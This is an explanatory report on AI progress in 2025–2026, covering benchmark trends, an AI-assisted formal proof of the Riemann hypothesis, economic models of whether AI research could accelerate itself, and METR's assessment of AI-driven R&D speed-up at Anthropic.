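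Individual benchmarks have saturated even faster than these trends suggest. In October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports in public software projects. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 80% of a cleaned-up subset. Second Thoughts reported that in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve almost none of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, though people can often solve them in a few minutes. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored around 85%.

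This history is a good reason not to read much into a score near zero, including METR's result on AI-designed tests, or a score near 100%. Language models had beaten people at a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when the models were still useless for most tasks. METR has likewise found that project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench, since a fix can pass the automatic tests and still be code that nobody wants to maintain.

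### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 avoid several of these problems because the answers could not have been in the training data. Two of the results concern Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether smooth solutions always stay smooth. In September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, posted papers on a forced version of the problem, showing that a smooth outside force can make some fluid equations break down in finite time. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of Navier–Stokes itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

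The institute's official description of the problem permits a smooth outside force, so a result of this kind could in principle qualify for the prize. Patel presumably had this result in mind when he referred to a solved Millennium problem on 13 November. But a week later, Hindustan Times still reported that only one of the seven had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s.

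The second result has much stronger public verification. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part one half, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable.

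Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, but that proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted that he didn't yet understand all of its arguments.

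Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The people checking the proof therefore compared the statement with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and found that the two matched exactly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions.

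Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these programs have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

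The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians extend the conjecture. On 22 November the Clay institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, more because of the institute's rules than because of doubt about the proof. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By Thanksgiving, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

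Anyone with enough computing power can run the checks, so it matters little that Anthropic, which had just gone public, had an obvious interest in this result. The proof is very strong evidence that AI can carry out sustained, original reasoning of the highest difficulty. METR's method of grading tasks can't be applied to this one, because no person had completed it in 167 years of trying.

But a proof in Lean is an extreme case of a task whose result is easy to check reliably, and a person chose the problem and the general approach. One success also can't show how dependable Claude is at research mathematics without a list of the problems it tried and failed to solve.

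### From test tasks to real work

METR designed its tasks to be tidy. Agents and people get the same self-contained instructions, and a program scores the result. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: agents never have to cooperate or compete with others, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a mistake. METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts notes that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

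Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were all too slow by the same factor, the horizons would change but the doubling time would not. METR compares them to new hires because they don't know the project, and someone who does might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would divide every horizon by ten, which would delay the forecast by ten months at an 89-day doubling time or nearly two years at a seven-month one. A mismatch that grows with task length would be a bigger problem for the trend. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

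Two tests that come closer to paid work gave very different results in autumn 2025. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. At launch, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with instructions and reference files supplied. Graders rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in just under half of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

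Much of the difference comes from how much of the job each test leaves to the AI. GDPval tasks begin after someone has worked out what to produce and gathered the materials. Many of the freelance projects also depend on video or three-dimensional models, which language models are poorly suited to handle. The 2.5% figure is over a year old and a poor guide to what current agents can do, but the contrast between the two tests is a reason not to treat "paid work" as a single category.

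Records from inside AI companies are more recent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 35% of those involving launching them. Naam combines such records with Google's and estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively, and he thinks the gap is widening.

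A rough calculation from OpenAI's table partly supports him. A logistic curve through the two March figures, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October figures give about 2 hours 10 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about five months. On this measure, performance on real tasks lags far behind performance on METR's but is improving at a broadly similar pace. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are fragile because each curve is fitted to only two points, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the year went on. Still, the pattern resembles Claude Opus 4.5's, with much more success on long tasks but little more reliability on short ones.

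Which horizon matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. If an agent has an independent 50% chance on each attempt and a program can recognise success, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works. Speeding up code is close to this case, so the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to it, except on tasks where the agent fails every time. Retrying helps much less when a mistake shows up only at the end of a large training run. A company would need success rates well above even 80% to let AI launch such runs unsupervised.

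## Whether AI research can feed on itself

If AI companies had agents they could trust with every part of research, including large training runs, progress would jump. It would keep accelerating only if better software added to the research effort faster than further improvements got harder to find. Economists have a standard model of these two effects, and most of the recent attempts to calculate whether an intelligence explosion is possible use a version of it.

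### The feedback model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe technology across a whole economy. For AI, let A be the level of software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given standard, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 19%, unless R rises to compensate.

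While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It equals the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the growth equation from the first section, p equals 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

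Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth in A after 3 years | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 16-fold | 5.3 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 9-fold | 15 years |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 123% | 6-fold | Never |

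Steady exponential growth would give an eightfold increase after three years, so someone living through the second case would have trouble telling that an explosion was under way. An r above 1 guarantees acceleration in this model, but it can be slow, and even slower at the same r. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is again 1.2, but A takes about 29 years to become infinite.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider an AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that it would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up divides every interval in the table by eight, so the first case would take 8 months and the second less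 than two years. Change could therefore be very abrupt even with a modest r, if automation arrived all at once and gave a large initial boost.

In practice, software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation, and they assume that r falls to zero as software approaches that limit. Their median estimate for the starting value of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On these assumptions, they give a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress ten. They also put the chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027* at very roughly 20%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the distance to the limit, which determines how long the acceleration can last,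 is mostly guesswork.

### When experiments need scarce chips

So far the model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. How much a shortage of chips would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution discussed earlier, usually written σ. If σ is 1 or more, enough good researchers can always make up for missing chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, and researchers and chips matter equally at the start, adding researchers with a fixed supply of chips cannot raise research effort above 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level.

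| Elasticity σ | Most that unlimited researchers can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of AIs, however capable, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be a very large increase, but research effort would stop growing once it reached the ceiling, and progress would then slow because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

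The elasticity, σ, can't be observed directly, but companies' responses to price changes provide evidence of it. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards chips in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace chips.

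Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current one, each experiment gets more expensive as models grow, and over this period its cost rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could set one off without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

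The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, therefore suggest either that an explosion is possible or that it almost certainly isn't, depending on the version of the model. The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Their estimates of σ would be the same if the true share were some other fixed number, but both could be wrong if the share changed over time. The assumption is especially risky for the version based on experiments, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

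*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but their estimates differ so widely that it is too early to conclude how the share changed over a decade.

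Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer the chip objection in a 2025 report for Forethought. They point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this benefit, because the same algorithms also raise the standard of the best model, which frontier experiments have to match. A company could use the savings to run more experiments at the old standard, but an explosion requires the standard to rise. Eth and Davidson's answer works only if researchers can learn enough from experiments well below the frontier, and the Muon optimizer shows that they sometimes can.

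The ratio of chips to researchers at AI companies has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence against the lowest ceilings in the table. This evidence is weaker if the experiments that matter are frontier-sized, because the best models grew along with the supply of chips.

The chip supply wouldn't stay fixed, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a company with better AI can earn more money to buy chips. But these gains would come too slowly to help much in an explosion that took months.

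### What past research says about r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If a technology improves by 10% a year while research effort grows by 20%, r is 0.5. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors made this method prominent in 2020. Their evidence suggests that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

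The hard part of that division is choosing which quantities to use. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light as a case. They had to abandon it because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they didn't know how to combine these into one measure of effort.

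Computer chess looks easier, because Stockfish, a leading chess program, is open-source and its developers have updated it frequently. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computing it needed to play at a given standard between 2013 and 2024, and estimated r at about 0.83. But they note that research effort could include only the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster when a field is new, and faster growth in research effort lowers the estimate of r. Across technologies, they often found that no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

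Others have applied similar methods to AI itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly uses the falling cost of getting a given score from a finished model, because automated researchers would be finished models running on chips. It also collects the earlier estimates, most of which appear in the table.

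| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson for Forethought | Several kinds of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
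| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The six central estimates cluster around 1, where they are least informative. They also aren't independent, because the researchers share data and build on each other's methods. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, takes its default value of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work on several kinds of software.

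Several of the estimates count only people as research effort, which overstates r if chips also contributed. Ho and Whitfill show that if chips account for about two-thirds of research effort and automation multiplies only the researchers' third, the effective returns fall to about a third of the headline figure. Their 1.89 for language models would become 0.63. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already adjusts for chips and for AI becoming smarter over time.

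Two reasonable measures of research effort can lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI progress accelerates. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, on a logarithmic scale, by growth of 0.86 in research staff, which gives 1.07, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and chips for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so they put the growth of research effort at about 1.10 on the same scale. Dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by 1.10 gives 0.84, which is below the threshold.

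### Diminishing returns and swarms of agents

Ramez Naam, who thinks time-horizon charts overstate what AI can do, argued in an older essay that designing better minds might be like working out from basic physics how a protein folds. The computing this takes rises so steeply with the size of the problem that a far more powerful machine can handle only slightly larger cases. If AI research is similar, β in the feedback model would rise as A does, so r could start above 1 and soon drop below it. But DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins well without doing that calculation, which suggests that a problem can be too hard to solve exactly and still have a good shortcut.

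Naam also argued that corporations are already more capable than any individual, yet none has set off a singularity. But a corporation's products don't normally join its workforce. A chipmaker's engineers may use computers that contain its own chips, but the company still has to hire more engineers one at a time. The explosion view depends on AI removing the need for that hiring.

Garicano and Imas find that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the feedback model, this means only that β is above zero. To show that an explosion won't happen, a sceptic has to show that β is larger than λ, with λ adjusted for the scarcity of chips.

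Naam's doubts about swarms of AI agents concern λ. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress 63-fold, but if it is 0.3, only eightfold. Agents that share training and blind spots might well have a lower λ than people do. An eightfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it would feed on itself only if β were below 0.3.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the standard model overestimates what swarms of AI copies can do. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks and lets AI do only those within its ability, however many copies there are.

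An explosion then requires fast enough progress in both the range of tasks AI can do and the computing power it needs to run. If AI doesn't learn new tasks, the ones left to people hold back progress. If it learns them but still needs as much computing power as before, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

To estimate how fast AI takes over new tasks, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. He calculated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. He then estimated the returns on capability, the counterpart of r for new tasks, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. That is well above the threshold of 1, while his estimate for the cost of running AI was 1.07, so that cost is more likely to prevent an explosion.

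When he drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The draws are more useful for showing that researchers should measure how fast efficiency improves. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other quantities together.

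His estimates about new tasks warrant less confidence than he gives them. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and that METR's tasks represent AI research. But METR's tasks are unusually tidy, and current models still fail some short ones. He also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training runs, so his 49% doesn't account for the problem Whitfill and Wu studied.

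### Automated researchers may not behave like human ones

All the estimates of r come from years in which people did nearly all of the research. To use this history, Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that automated research effort is interchangeable with human effort. There are good reasons to think it isn't, but they don't all support the same side of the debate.

When a company doubles its research staff, some of the new people repeat what others are doing. Doubling every researcher's speed causes no such duplication, because each can see the results of earlier work before starting the next piece. Human researchers can't double their thinking speed, so past data mostly cover growing teams. Automated researchers could have a higher λ to the extent that extra computing makes them faster instead of more numerous, though faster researchers would also spend more of their time waiting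 for experiments.

Better software would also make each automated researcher smarter. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million times as much effective computing might give a company 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed supply only 4,000 times as much labour, so for research effort to grow in proportion to A, the gain in ability has to contribute another factor of 250. It might contribute far more, because a smarter researcher can have ideas that no number of weaker ones would, but human data provide little evidence about this.

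Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training language models was about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the best models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would get less from its automated researchers than past progress would lead us to expect. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might find different improvements.

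Dividing one growth rate by another gives r only when the technology is growing at a steady rate. Growth would not be steady during an explosion, so the method would not work then.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume full automation. They ask whether AI's current help with research is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

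- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort,
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable,
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each round of progress leads to a larger one. They estimate the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's index, the ECI, and estimate the third number at about 6.5. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra ECI point increased research effort by about 15%.

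To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were accurate and AI had given them no help at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their productivity would have risen only 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making people more productive at their own tasks also raises total research effort by less, because research needs chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

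This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average, and the recent figure could be much higher. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the latest gains would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the first number to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

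In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing, training the model takes about half as much computing as before, and improving the process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of models.

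The loop could also continue without broad progress in AI, because it requires only the skills that improve algorithms. AI might rapidly get better at optimising code and proving theorems while improving little at most other work in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a system built only to improve algorithms might discover how to learn from little experience, which could quickly turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one.

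## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Calculations about an intelligence explosion need an estimate of how much existing AI speeds up AI research, which few people outside the AI companies could try to measure before autumn 2026. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

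### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Zvi, who quotes the assessment at length, says the records they could consult included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had contributed on its own.

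In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Twice the old pace

The clearest figure METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

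The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR estimated about 2 but said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

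It is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump with only a year of data. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year on an index, and one year it gains 13 more from an unusually successful training run. Its pace nearly doubles that year, then returns to 15 the next. Zvi thinks someone looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic's Mythos was such a jump. METR also had scores for newer models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Zvi argues that a single jump no longer explains the faster pace once those models are included.

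The result surprised METR's researchers. They had expected less because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment. Zvi notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which makes the result more striking. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubled while compute contributed the same amount as before, the contribution from algorithms must have tripled.

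But the figure covers one company and only what METR calls "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much, as well as disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and its progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also lists reasons it might be too cautious, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

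### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If this means 80% of the increase over Anthropic's old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. METR did not publish this figure; it is calculated from METR's guess. If AI's share were only just over half, the same calculation would give about 1.5 times.

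The calculation also mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is METR's guess for October 2026, by which time AI's contribution had grown. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic credited its human researchers with Mythos Preview's jump in ability, though it wouldn't share details.

Ruling out training compute doesn't show that AI caused the rest, because better ideas from people, more staff or better training data could also have done so. METR saw evidence on these alternatives that it could not publish, so outsiders can't tell how it got from "something other than compute" to 80%. The 80% is a judgement, while the 1.9 comes with a confidence interval and a described method.

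The people METR interviewed said AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, not by working alone. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But people still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The other 74% could also include the most important parts of training. Benjamin Todd, in a post that Zvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and gets Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that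 year. But AI probably took over the easiest work first, so the six months it took to reach about a quarter of it are a poor guide to how long the last quarter of the work will take.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This finding bears directly on the chip objection to an intelligence explosion, but METR isn't confident in it, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

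Even if a doubling were certain, it would be weak evidence about the longer run. A company would pass through a doubling on its way to an explosion, but also on its way to a limit, if a shortage of chips restricts how far automation can raise research effort. To tell which path a company was on, METR would need to see whether each further gain in AI's ability sped up research by more than the last.

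### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate implies. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

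If the employees were right, an explosion would look less likely. In the feedback model from the previous section, progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. If twelve times the effort made progress only about 1.7 times as fast, λ would be roughly 0.2, lower than any value considered there. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because this calculation ignores the part of progress that comes from growth in computing power. But the employees probably overestimated their gains.

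METR had good reason to suspect this because it had already seen software developers misjudge AI's effect. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR recruited 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

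The 19% slowdown METR measured is out of date, because the models used are now more than a year and a half old. The developers also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI assistant. Their misjudgment is more relevant to Anthropic's polls, because they had just done the work and still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025 with newer tools, but by then developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, because he dreaded doing them by hand. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its benefit. This bias grows as AI improves, so such trials, the most rigorous method available in 2025, may never reliably measure how much 2026 models help.

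Anthropic has used surveys in its official risk assessments too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 risk report on AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

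Later, Anthropic's survey put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at a factor of four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if its technical staff instead got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

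Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double how much each Anthropic researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

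Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was about a third of software work. A simple model based on that share makes research output proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of one third, with everything else held constant. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Kwa's argument assumes that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output is only about 1.6 times as high. The case for more than a doubling therefore depends on the quality of the code, which only Anthropic can inspect.

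### Evidence that seems to conflict

Epoch AI's public index shows no such doubling over the past year. Epoch found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. But in its data up to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with the period from March 2024, so the doubling would come on top of most of the earlier speedup.

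Unreleased models explain part of this conflict, though less than one might expect. The public index can't include them because nobody outside Anthropic can test them, and Models 2 to 4 finished training only between July and October. According to Infobae, the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it added the newer models.

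The rest of the gap probably comes from what each index covers. Epoch's frontier line follows the best score from any company, so one company can double its pace without moving the line much, especially if it starts behind. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models is consistent with this explanation. When Anthropic releases models as capable as its internal ones, the public index should steepen. If it doesn't, Anthropic's gains may be specific to the benchmarks in its own index.

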